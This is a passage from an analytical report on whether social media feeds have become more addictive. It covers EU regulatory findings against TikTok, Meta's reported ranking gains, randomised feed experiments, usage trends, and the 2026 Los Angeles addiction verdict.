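The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids the problem by regulating how a platform handles risk instead of approving a particular version of its feed. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains that a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of its design every year and take effective measures against them. It must also assess any new function that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks before launching it. In 2024 TikTok withdrew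 a scheme that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos, after the European Commission objected that the company had launched it without such an assessment.

The European Commission opened its main case against TikTok in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on addictive design two years later. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. In the Commission's view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested remedies such as phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks (also at night) and changing the recommender.

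Most of this stays the same when the model is retrained. Infinite scroll, for example, doesn't depend on which model picks the videos. The Commission also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These signs describe users' behaviour, so a regulator can track them month by month while the feed changes. They are imperfect, since a teenager may be awake at midnight for other reasons, but they indicate problematic use better than total watch time does.

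In November 2026 the European Commission turned to the ranking itself. Its second finding, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to interest in a subject such as sadness or body image by showing more and more of it. According to UNN's *The EU has brought serious accusations against TikTok*, which relays The Guardian, officials said that a single video might be harmless and that the risk came from dozens of similar ones. Testing videos individually would not detect that risk. The officials also said that when users pressed "not interested" on a video about eating habits, the feed kept showing them videos about diets and body image.

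The finding supports the drift argument less than it may seem to. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* notes that this finding concerns what the algorithm shows people, whereas the earlier finding concerned how the app keeps them scrolling. A run of similar videos about dieting can harm someone with an eating disorder even if the videos never become more extreme and she watches no longer than before.

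The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, and test its algorithm regularly, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). These remedies apply to the process that keeps producing new versions of the feed, which makes more sense than judging one version. But TikTok could remove viewing time from the ranking formula and still keep whichever changes increased viewing time in A/B tests. To prevent that, the Commission would also need rules about how TikTok decides which changes to launch.

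*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) criticises the DSA's enforcement for relying on platforms' own reports about risks and remedies. The European Commission also drew on TikTok's internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts for its February findings. Dittmer, a researcher at Amnesty International, wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. Amnesty's research suggests how an outside test might work. Amnesty tracked what the feed showed to a child's account and found that a few sad videos could lead to a stream of depressive ones, some with suicidal content, in under an hour. A tester can repeat this after every retraining, but the results show only what the feed offers and can't establish how a real child responds.

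TikTok disputes all of this. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November, TikTok said the Commission had misrepresented how the platform works. *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (Infobae, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had made five sets of accusations against TikTok and imposed no fine. Both findings remain preliminary, and TikTok can inspect the file, reply and offer changes. If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives 2027 as the earliest likely date for this.

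That outcome is far from certain. The Commission has issued 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies (Temu, AliExpress and X), according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Erkul Dayanç's *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has taken the same approach to Facebook and Instagram, and that case is also still open.

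On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would rely less on proving effects. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a company that broke the law's rules on addictive design would be acting unfairly in law, and an authority would not have to show that the design had influenced anyone's decision. This would make the law more like a drug schedule, except that it would list design features instead of substances.

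The proposal would let users switch such features off, but several members of the European Parliament say they should be off by default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. TikTok's experience gives them some support. The DSA already entitles its users to a feed without personalisation, and a Commission official told Politico that 0.2% of them choose it. Many may prefer the personalised feed, but how a company presents the choice also matters. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people limited their use after a survey walked them through the settings.

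## What happens to use when ranking is improved, weakened or removed

The 0.2% of TikTok users who switch off personalisation chose to do without it, so their behaviour can't show how personalisation affects everyone else. Randomised experiments are more informative. Companies mostly publish tests of improvements to ranking, while outside researchers have more often tested what people do without it.

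### Gains that platforms report

Meta regularly tells investors how much its recommendation work has raised use. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) reports the figures that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave for the second quarter of 2025. The later figures in the table come from Meta's calls with investors in October 2025 and in January, April and July 2026. Threads is Meta's text app, and Reels are its short videos.

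| Quarter | App | Reported gain | What Meta credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Facebook | 5% more time | Better recommendations |
| Q2 2025 | Instagram | 6% more time | Better recommendations |
| Q3 2025 | Facebook | 5% more time | Recommendation systems |
| Q3 2025 | Threads | 10% more time | That quarter's ranking changes |
| Q4 2025 | Facebook | 7% more views of unpaid posts and videos | That quarter's changes |
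| Q4 2025 | Threads | 20% more time | That quarter's changes |
| Q1 2026 | Instagram | 10% more time on Reels | That quarter's ranking changes |
| Q1 2026 | Facebook, US and Canada | 9% more video watching | That quarter's ranking changes |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram | Time up at least 10% on a year earlier | "Largely" recommendations |
| Q2 2026 | Facebook, US and Canada | Video time up over 10% on a year earlier | Ranking improvements |

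Single changes to a ranking system usually do much less than this. In July 2026 Meta described its largest ranking release for Reels so far, which combined a new model design with a longer record of each user's behaviour. The release raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. A company would need 64 releases with the same effect to raise sessions by 10%. Meta said the release did particularly well on time spent, but gave no figure.

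Other companies' results are of a similar size. Kuaishou's OneRec raised time in the main app by 0.54% and time in a lighter version of the app by 1.24%. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube adapted reinforcement learning to a recommender that shows several videos at once. In a live test, this raised viewing time by 0.85%, although people watched slightly fewer videos. The journalist Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that year that Chen had called the new recommender YouTube's most successful launch in two years. If the best launch in two years raises viewing time by about 1%, mature platforms probably improve through many small steps.

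In a live test of HSTU, which its designers at Meta reported in 2024, people took the platform's main engagement action 12.4% more often and its main consumption action 4.4% more often. These results look like an exception, but they count actions on one part of a platform, and people can press "like" more often without staying any longer.

Meta's quarterly figures therefore presumably combine the effects of many launches, not all of which improved prediction. Software now dubs videos into other languages, and by April 2026 more than half a billion people on each of Facebook and Instagram were watching translated videos every week, according to Meta. The company had said in January that dubbing was adding to time on Instagram. In the selection model used earlier, this gain comes from a larger inventory, not better prediction. Meta's models also pick up new posts sooner now, and the share of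 recommended Reels published the same day has more than doubled in a year, to over 30%.

### Why the gains do not add up

Meta's totals suggest that Facebook use rose by much less than the roughly 22% implied by compounding its gains of 5%, 7% and 9% over the nine months from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Meta said that Facebook video time grew by more than 8% worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, its largest quarter-on-quarter gain in four years, and that video time in the second quarter was 9% higher than a year before. If both statements use the same definition, almost all of that year's growth came in one quarter, and the other three quarterly changes added up to about 1%. Yet Meta had credited its own work with 5% more time on Facebook in one of those three quarters and 7% more views in another.

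The comparison is rough because the individual gains refer to different things (first all time on Facebook, then views, then video in two countries) and because viewing varies by season. Still, there are good reasons to expect such a gap.

A 5% gain in an A/B test means that use is 5% higher than it would have been without the change, not necessarily 5% higher than in the previous quarter. If a rival's new feature would otherwise have cut use by 5%, the gain only keeps use roughly level.

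The measured gains are also too high on average, because companies launch the changes that did well in tests, and some of those did well by luck. Suppose a company tests 100 changes, each of which really raises watching by 0.1%, and the random error in each test has a standard deviation of 0.1%. If it launches every change with a measured gain above 0.2%, it will launch about 16, with an average measured gain of 0.25%. Together they appear to add 4%, but the true total is 1.6%. Minyong Lee and Milan Shen, then at Airbnb, worked out a correction for this bias in 2018 and called it the winner's curse. The bias is smaller in very large tests, because they have less random error.

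Gains can also overlap. Suppose one team improves how well the model identifies what videos are about, and another gives it a longer viewing history. Either change might lead the feed to recommend the same chess videos that a viewer would like but wasn't being shown. If the teams test their changes at the same time against the old feed, both will count the extra chess viewing, so adding their results together would count it twice.

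Many effects change after the test ends. In Facebook's long tests of notifications and of rules against clickbait, both described earlier, the results after a year or two were the opposite of the early ones. A two-week test will also underestimate the eventual gain if extra use strengthens a habit, as it did in the digital addiction experiment.

Some of the added time also comes from the same company's other apps. Suppose people spend 10 minutes a day on Threads and new ranking adds 2 minutes, of which 1.5 come out of their time on Instagram. The Threads team can truthfully report a 20% gain, but total time on Meta's apps has risen by only half a minute a day.

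Finally, a company chooses which results to announce. For Facebook, Meta reported time spent in one quarter, views in the next, and video watching in two countries in the quarter after that. Meta also describes the causes loosely. On the January 2026 call, it attributed the 7% rise in views to "ranking and product efforts", but *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026), Meta's public summary of the same results, attributes the rise to ranking improvements alone. Executives have a strong reason to show that spending on AI raises use. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Meta (2026), the company's costs were 68% higher than a year earlier and its operating income was 37% lower. The individual figures are probably accurate, since American companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, but nobody outside Meta knows what it left out.

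According to Meta, Zuckerberg told investors in April 2026 that the trend over several years showed "an increasing return on the amount that we can improve engagement", a claim unusually close to the drift argument. The table can't confirm this. Instagram's gain rises from 6% to 10%, but the first figure covers the whole app and the second covers only Reels. If Reels took up half of people's time on Instagram, 10% more time on Reels would add 5% to the total, even if none of it was taken from the rest of the app. The gain for Threads rises from 10% to 20%, but Threads is a young app, so its engineers may still have easy improvements to make. Zuckerberg may be right, but showing it would take gains measured in the same way each year, and he didn't provide them.

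### What people do without ranking

The best-known removal experiment took place around the 2020 American election, before Reels became a large part of Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move randomly chosen volunteers to a chronological feed for three months, as reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and about 21,000 on Instagram, including those who kept the ranked feed.

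Participants with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time there than the average American monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Replacing the ranked feed with the chronological one therefore cut their time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 is 0.79). On Instagram, the two groups spent 107% and 84% more time than average, a cut of about 11%.

These are large effects by the standards of A/B tests. OneRec's gain on Kuaishou's main app was about a fortieth of the Facebook effect, though OneRec replaced a recommender that was already good, while the Facebook study replaced ranking with a chronological feed. But without the ranking Facebook had refined for more than a decade, these fairly heavy users still spent about four fifths as much time there. In 2020, at least, most of their use evidently came from friends, groups, notifications and habit rather than the order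 of the posts.

Participants spent some of the lost time on other apps. Among those whose phones the researchers could track, people who lost the ranked Facebook feed used Instagram more, and people who lost the ranked Instagram feed used TikTok and YouTube more. The effect on total time online was therefore smaller than the effect on time spent on Facebook or Instagram.

The ranked feed also changed during the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked feed, and it is hard to say whether this made the difference in time spent larger or smaller.

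An earlier test inside Facebook had a different result. According to leaked documents that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz described in 2021, a Facebook researcher nearly switched off ranking for 0.05% of users in 2018. Those users spent more time scrolling, apparently looking for something worth reading, and saw more advertisements. They also hid 50% more posts. Worse ranking can therefore increase time spent, at least for a while, so time alone can be a misleading measure of whether a feed has improved.

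Chronological order suits a feed of posts from friends, but feeds like TikTok's draw on strangers' videos from the whole platform, and the newest of those would be close to a random selection. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Aarushi Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, some of whom got randomly selected posts instead of the personalised ranking. Those users saw 27% less toxic content, mainly because people with a taste for it used the platform less. Survey answers suggested that they went elsewhere. Personalisation therefore seems to matter most to people with strong tastes that a random selection rarely serves.

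Removing a ranked feed may not undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their political views moved to the right. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow new accounts, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. Experiments that remove ranking for existing users may therefore understate its full effect, because those users keep the follows, groups and habits they acquired under it. Participants in the 2020 experiment had also used ranked feeds for years before it began.

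*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, describes an experiment that left the ranking in place but removed some of what it selected. The researchers gave 742 people a browser extension, which for some of them hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. That group spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. Removing this material reduces use, which helps to explain why a company might leave it in.

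Evidence about autoplay and infinite scroll is scarcer, although the European Commission's case against TikTok relies on both. In a study of 76 Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) found that turning off autoplay shortened viewing sessions and reduced daily watching. The size of the effect may not carry over to short-video feeds, because Netflix users choose a programme, whereas a feed selects the next item for them. No comparable public experiment seems to have isolated infinite scroll on a large feed. A company could run one in a few weeks by giving some users a page that ends after fifty videos, with a button to load more.

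### Less time or less unwanted time

Almost all of these studies measure time spent or something close to it, such as sessions, views or clicks. They don't show whether people who spent a fifth less time on Facebook with the chronological feed had wanted to spend that time there.

A few of the studies provide hints about unwanted use. In Facebook's 2018 test, people hid some posts, which shows that they disliked part of what they saw, but not that they had trouble stopping. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found signs that toxic material arouses curiosity without necessarily making people better off. Similarly, Milli and colleagues found that the ranking chose angry tweets that people hardly preferred.

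The digital addiction experiment measured unwanted use much more directly, through the limits people set for themselves, but it didn't vary the ranking. Researchers could combine the two methods by giving people with ranked and chronological feeds the same option to limit their time. None of the ranking experiments described here tested whether ranking changes problematic use, so the inference from "ranking raises use" to "ranking causes addiction" depends on other evidence.

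People who use their right under the EU's Digital Services Act to opt out of personalised feeds may also be cutting down on social media in other ways. If they then watch less, the change of feed may have had little to do with it, so opt-outs do not reliably show the effect of personalisation.

Users who chose a feed without profiling have also found it hard to keep. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled in favour of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep that choice. Until then, the apps could return to the personalised feed when people closed and reopened them. Someone who chose the feed without profiling might therefore have spent most of their time on the personalised one, which makes comparisons of use even less reliable.

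A platform or regulator could still learn from the opt-out by randomly inviting some users to try it. Suppose 5.2% of invited users switch, compared with 0.2% of the others, and average daily watching is half a minute lower in the invited group. The invitation led an extra 5% of people to switch, so they watched about 10 minutes less a day on average (0.5/0.05), provided the invitation had no effect on anyone else. That figure would apply only to people who switch when invited, but they are probably the people a prominent opt-out would help.

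### A group held on an old feed

Comparing a feed with and without ranking shows how much ranking adds to use at the time of the experiment, but not whether it adds more each year. The 2020 experiment would have had the same result whether ranking accounted for a fifth of time on Facebook in 2015, 2020 and 2025, or its share doubled over that period.

To test whether newer versions of its ranking system increase use, a company could keep a randomly chosen group on an old version for several years while everyone else gets each new version. If newer versions do increase use, the gap between the groups should widen.

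The company would have to keep the old design (the model's structure, its training targets and the weights in the ranking formula) but continue to retrain the model on fresh data. Without retraining, the old model would get steadily worse, and the gap between it and the current system would widen even if the current system had not improved.

A widening gap could also come from habit. Suppose a ranking improvement in the first year adds 2 minutes of viewing a day, and the extra viewing slowly strengthens people's habits, so that the gap is 3 minutes after two years and 3.5 after three. Someone looking only at the first two years might think the ranking was still improving. An experiment at Pandora, an American music-streaming service, shows that an effect can grow even when each group's treatment stays the same. The company gave almost 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising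 for 21 months (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018). More advertising reduced listening, and the full experiment found an effect three times as large as a one-month test would have found.

To separate the effect of habit from that of better ranking, a company could freeze the ranking for a new group of users every year and measure each group after the same length of time. Suppose people in the group frozen in 2027 watch 2 minutes a day less than everyone else in 2028. If the gaps for the groups frozen in 2028 and 2029 are also 2 minutes after a year, ranking improvements are still adding viewing time at a steady pace. Gaps of 1 minute and then half a minute would suggest that ranking was approaching a limit, while gaps of 3 and then 4 minutes would support Zuckerberg's claim of increasing returns. Habit has had the same time to build up in every group, so it can't explain why the gaps differ.

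Even this design would miss changes in the videos. Creators make videos for the current ranking, and the frozen groups see those videos too. If creators had learned what ranks well and made more gripping videos as a result, all the groups would watch more, and comparing them would not reveal the change. The experiment isolates the ranking model's contribution, which is the subject of the argument about falling loss. The broader claim about feeds would also need evidence on the videos.

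Companies can keep such groups for years. Facebook has withheld advertisements from a random set of users since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2024) compared these users with those who saw advertisements and found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook. Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer rules against clickbait is closer to the experiment needed here, because it varied the ranking formula. But it compared two sets of rules and did not measure the benefit of successive ranking models.

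Twitter came closest to testing whether ranking's effect on use grows over time. When it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used that group to compare the reach of politicians' tweets with and without ranking in 2020. The company could have used the same group to measure how much time ranking added in each year from 2016. This would have shown whether the effect was growing, though some of the growth could have come from users' habits building up. The published study covers only the reach of political content.

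No platform appears to have published a study in which it kept some people on an old ranking model for years and compared their use with other users'. Technology companies often keep new changes from a group of users for a few months to measure the combined effect of many launches, so Meta may have some of the necessary data, but its executives don't explain how they calculate their quarterly figures. Since October 2025, EU law has allowed approved researchers to request internal data from very large platforms, which could include results from any long-running groups they still keep.

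## Whether feeds have become more addictive over the years

Without a published comparison of old and new ranking models, outsiders have to rely on trends in how people use these apps. Trends are weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because phones, fashions and laws change along with the ranking. They can still show whether there is a rise to explain, but the answer depends on which sense of "addictive" one uses.

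### Captured time

The best-known recent figures suggest that people in rich countries spend less time on social media than they did a few years ago. In October 2025 the Financial Times published an analysis of surveys of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries by GWI, a market research company. According to *Has social media finally peaked?* (2025), The Irish Times' reprint of the analysis, use peaked in 2022. By the end of 2024, adults in developed countries reported spending an average of 2 hours 20 minutes a day on social media, almost 10% less than at the peak. Use fell most among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users.

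Use kept rising only in North America, where by 2024 it was 15% higher than in Europe. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok rank their feeds in much the same way on both continents, so better or worse ranking can't fully explain either trend.

People have suggested too early before that social media use had peaked. Statista's *Global average daily time spent on social media per internet user* puts the average at 90 minutes a day in 2012 and 142 in 2021. The 2021 figure was three minutes below the previous year's, which led Statista to ask whether social media was already past its peak. The later fall, of about 15 minutes over two years, is more convincing evidence of a peak. But the Financial Times analysis stops at the end of 2024, and no update on the same basis seems to have appeared in 2026.

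GWI's figures also depend on people's own estimates, which are poor. Parry and colleagues pooled studies comparing estimated with logged media use and found a correlation of only about 0.4 (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2021). These errors would distort the trend only if they changed over time. That could happen as feeds fill up with strangers' videos, because people may stop thinking of YouTube as "social media" and leave it out of their answers.

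Ofcom, the British communications regulator, uses measured time instead. Its *Online Nation Report 2025* (2025) found that British adults spent 4 hours 30 minutes a day online in May 2025, ten minutes more than a year earlier. The trade article *Younger internet users wary of social media but mostly happy with experiences* adds that this was 31 minutes more than in 2021, a rise of about 13%.

Much of that time was spent on things other than feeds, such as messages, maps and shopping. But daily time on YouTube rose from 47 to 51 minutes in a year, not counting YouTube on television sets. So a British person could have told GWI that she used social media less even though her phone recorded more time on a feed.

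Total time on an app also depends on how many people use it. In Ofcom's figures, X's reach fell from 45% of online adults to 39% in a year, which would have cut its total even if each remaining user had spent as long on it as before. TikTok's reach grew to 56%. In the United States, 68% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 use TikTok, a share that Pew Research Center (2026) describes as relatively stable. About one teenager in five reports being on TikTok "almost constantly", compared with 16% in Pew's 2022 survey. This suggests that some teenagers are using it more heavily while the number of users has barely changed, though "almost constantly" is the teenagers' own impression rather than a measurement.

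The average per user can also fall when newcomers watch little, just as it rises when light users quit. Figures from different sources are even harder to compare. *New report* (2025), from the marketing agency We Are Social, gives British Android users an average of 46 minutes a day on Instagram, while Ofcom's figure for adults who visit Instagram is 20 minutes. The agency covers only Android phones, and the two sources probably also differ in whom they count as a user. The gap between their figures is far larger than any yearly change in either, so a headline that compares an old figure from one source with a new figure from another means very little.

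### Unwanted use

No long-term data track unwanted use the way Allcott and colleagues measured it in 2020, by giving people a tool to limit themselves. The closest substitutes are surveys that ask people whether they think they spend too long online. According to the BBC's *Fewer UK adults posting on social media, Ofcom finds*, in late 2025 Ofcom asked British adults for the first time how they felt about their screen time, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

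The share of American teenagers who told Pew they spend too much time on social media was 36% in 2022, 27% in 2023 and 45% in 2024. Swings of that size more likely reflect the other questions in the survey, or how much teenagers had been hearing about the subject, since feeds surely didn't become much easier to put down in one year and much harder in the next.

Two other changes are consistent with a rise in unwanted use but don't establish it. In GWI's surveys, the shares of people who use social media for friendship, self-expression and meeting strangers have each fallen by over 25% since 2014, while more people open the apps by reflex to fill spare time. British adults also spent more time online in 2025 than in 2024, but Ofcom found that the share who thought being online was good for their mental health fell from 33% to 29%. However, people who open an app by reflex may be content to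 have done so, and Ofcom's question covers the whole internet, including scams and bad news.

Repeating the 2020 experiment every few years with similar people would produce a better series of data. If the same tool cut use by 16% in 2020 and by 25% in 2027, that would be fairly direct evidence that a larger share of people's use had become unwanted.

### Problematic use

The clearest reported rise is in problematic social media use among schoolchildren. In 2024 the European office of the World Health Organization published results from Health Behaviour in School-aged Children, a survey of pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 that runs every four years. In the 2022 round, which covered almost 280,000 pupils in 44 countries and regions, 11% met the survey's criteria for problematic use, up from 7% in 2018. The 2022 rate was 13% for girls and 9% for boys.

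The survey uses nine yes-or-no questions about the past year, such as whether the pupil has tried to spend less time on social media and failed. Pupils who answer yes to at least six count as problematic users. With a cut-off like this, a modest change in the typical pupil can produce a large change in the share of problematic users. If pupils' tendency toward problematic use follows a bell curve, moving the whole curve up by a quarter of a standard deviation raises the share above the cut-off from 7% to 11%.

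The cause of the rise is hard to identify because TikTok became popular among European pupils and the Covid-19 pandemic began between the two rounds. Many pupils in the second round were describing a year of restrictions. They had also heard more adults talk about social media addiction, which may have made them more likely to recognise the symptoms in themselves. Two rounds can't show whether the rise has continued, and the international results of the next round, for 2025–26, do not seem to be out yet.

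Pooled estimates from other studies don't show whether feeds have become more addictive, because the measured rate of addiction depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. Cecilia Cheng and colleagues (2021) combined 63 samples, from 32 countries, that had used either the Bergen scale or the Facebook questionnaire it was based on. About 5% of people counted as addicted under the strictest scoring and about 25% under a looser one. If researchers moved from the strict rule to the loose one over ten years, published rates would rise about fivefold even if nobody's behaviour changed.

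Olson and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by comparing average scores on a single smartphone addiction questionnaire. They used 83 samples from 24 countries, collected between 2014 and 2020, and found that scores had risen. However, the samples were mostly young volunteers, with different people each year. The questions were also about phones rather than feeds, and someone may reasonably agree that she couldn't stand to be without her phone because it holds her bank account, train tickets and work email.

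### What happens to one viewer

Averages across a country also hide what happens to individuals. In 2025 the Washington Post asked its readers to donate their TikTok histories. It received them from 1,100 users and built a database of roughly 15 million videos shown to them over six months of 2024, according to the introduction to The Washington Post's *Spending hours on TikTok?* (2025). For the analysis of daily time, it followed 800 American users. Gallagher (2025), in *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, gives the results:

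| Point in the study | Light users, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Start | 32 |
| After 1 week | 45 |
| After 1 month | 54 |
| After 5 months | 71 |

Heavy users stayed at around four hours a day throughout.

Light users' time more than doubled, which would be expected if the feed was learning their tastes, but also if they were forming a habit. Someone who opens TikTok on the same bus every morning for five months will eventually do it without thinking, even if the videos are no better than in the first week.

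Part of the increase may come from how the chart sorts people. *Analyzing TikTok Usage* (Pasricha, 2025) explains that the chart orders users by how active they were at the start. Suppose a woman averages an hour a day but watches for only 30 minutes a day in quiet weeks. If the study begins in a quiet week, she counts as a light user, and her time doubles in her next ordinary week. This could explain much of the jump in the first week, but it is less likely to explain the later climb from 45 to 71 minutes, because quiet weeks don't last for months.

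The same reasoning applies in reverse to the heavy users. Some of them must have started in an unusually busy week, so their average should have fallen afterwards. Because it stayed level, their underlying use may have risen slightly. The Post wrote that TikTok gets even its heaviest users to swipe and watch more, which is compatible with a steady four hours if they were going through videos faster.

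The sample was also self-selected. FlowingData's *Analysis of TikTok usage transforming new users to power users* (2025) notes that the newspaper recruited its own readers, who may differ from other TikTok users. People who had tried the app and deleted it were unlikely to send in a history, so the figures probably overstate how much an average newcomer's use grows.

An experiment could separate the effect of personalisation from that of habit, because TikTok lets users reset their recommendations. After five months, researchers could ask a random half of their volunteers to reset theirs, which would remove the feed's personalisation without changing the volunteers' habits. If use fell from 71 minutes to 55 among those who reset and didn't fall among the others, about 16 minutes would be due to personalisation.

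Even then, the result would concern how a feed adapts to one person, which takes months and seems to level off. The drift argument is about whether this year's feed is more addictive than an older one. To test that, TikTok could compare people who joined in 2020 with people who joined in 2025 over their first five months. If the later group's time on the app rose further and faster, that would support the argument, although better videos or having more friends already on the app could also explain the difference.

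### What company documents show

The companies have records that could settle some of this, and lawsuits have exposed a small part of them. In October 2024 Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against TikTok with faulty redactions, which allowed reporters at Kentucky Public Radio to read passages from internal documents. TikTok had worked out that people form a habit after watching 260 videos, which takes under 35 minutes at eight seconds each. The state's investigators, not TikTok, added that a user is then likely to become addicted. A threshold this low can hardly mark clinical addiction, since most people who try the app must pass it within a day or two.

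The documents revealed more about TikTok's safeguards. When the company tested a tool that prompts teenagers to limit their time, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok had planned to judge the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. TikTok said the complaint quoted the documents misleadingly and out of context.

Meta's documents include several estimates of how many users have a problem, but most of the difference between them comes from where the researchers drew the line, so listing them in order of publication would misleadingly suggest a steep rise. In 2019 Facebook researchers published an estimate that 3.1% of American users had serious problems with their use. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that a later internal study put compulsive use that affected sleep, work or relationships at about 12.5%. In a brief unsealed in November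 2025, school districts suing the company claimed that the survey behind the 3.1% had also found milder problems in another 55%, which would bring the total to about 58%.

The same brief describes a 2020 experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and said that participants' expectations had probably influenced the results. The objection is fair and applies to most studies of abstinence, but Meta was better placed than anyone to run a more careful study.

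At a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, lawyers showed jurors internal Meta documents about attracting young users. According to one, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), the company should recruit children as "tweens" if it wanted to succeed with teenagers. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to come back to Instagram as to a rival app. News reports from the trial also described a list of milestones from 2022, in which average daily time on Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg testified that these were a rough check for senior managers, not goals. The list shows that Meta expected time on Instagram to rise by about 5% a year, but not whether it did, or how much of the growth was to come from better ranking.

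As far as reporters and court filings have described them, none of these documents contains repeated measurements of how hard the feed is to put down.

### The verdict and the word "addiction"

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial was a 20-year-old Californian called Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, known the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The jurors held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. The damages came to $6 million, half of them punitive. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

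The companies disputed that their platforms could be addictive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026), Meta argued that Kaley's troubles had other sources, including her home life, and said afterwards that a teenager's mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site.

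Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called Kaley's extreme use problematic but denied that it was evidence of addiction, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*. He told the court that by problematic use he meant spending more time on Instagram than one feels good about. This definition is close to unwanted use and leaves out the harm to daily life that researchers mean by "problematic use". Anna Lembke, the psychiatrist who described algorithms as finding each person's perfect drug, testified for Kaley.

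Some researchers with no part in the case also think that calling heavy use an addiction does harm. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) surveyed American Instagram users and found that 18% thought they were at least somewhat addicted, while only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In an experiment, prompting people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it. Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is better described as habit. If they are right, some of the reported rise in addiction may come from more people calling their use an addiction. Still, 2% of Instagram's American users would be millions of people.

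The jury didn't have to settle this dispute, because a civil jury decides whether each claim is more likely true than not, and none of the findings required a medical diagnosis. The verdict is evidence that most of the jurors, after seven weeks of testimony, thought the design had harmed one woman, but it doesn't measure how many others the design has harmed.

Court proceedings since then have added little evidence. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and Google did the same within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). No appeal court seems to have ruled on the verdict by December 2026.

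Most of the other test cases ended in settlements. In the first school district case due to go to trial, the four companies agreed to pay about $27 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to AFP's *Social Media Giants Paid $27m In US School Lawsuit Settlement* (2026). Jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, which involved two more teenagers, began in late October. Meta settled with the remaining plaintiff within days, and Snap then settled with both. Novak Jones's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the next test trials are due to start in March 2027. About 9,800 injury cases are still pending, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

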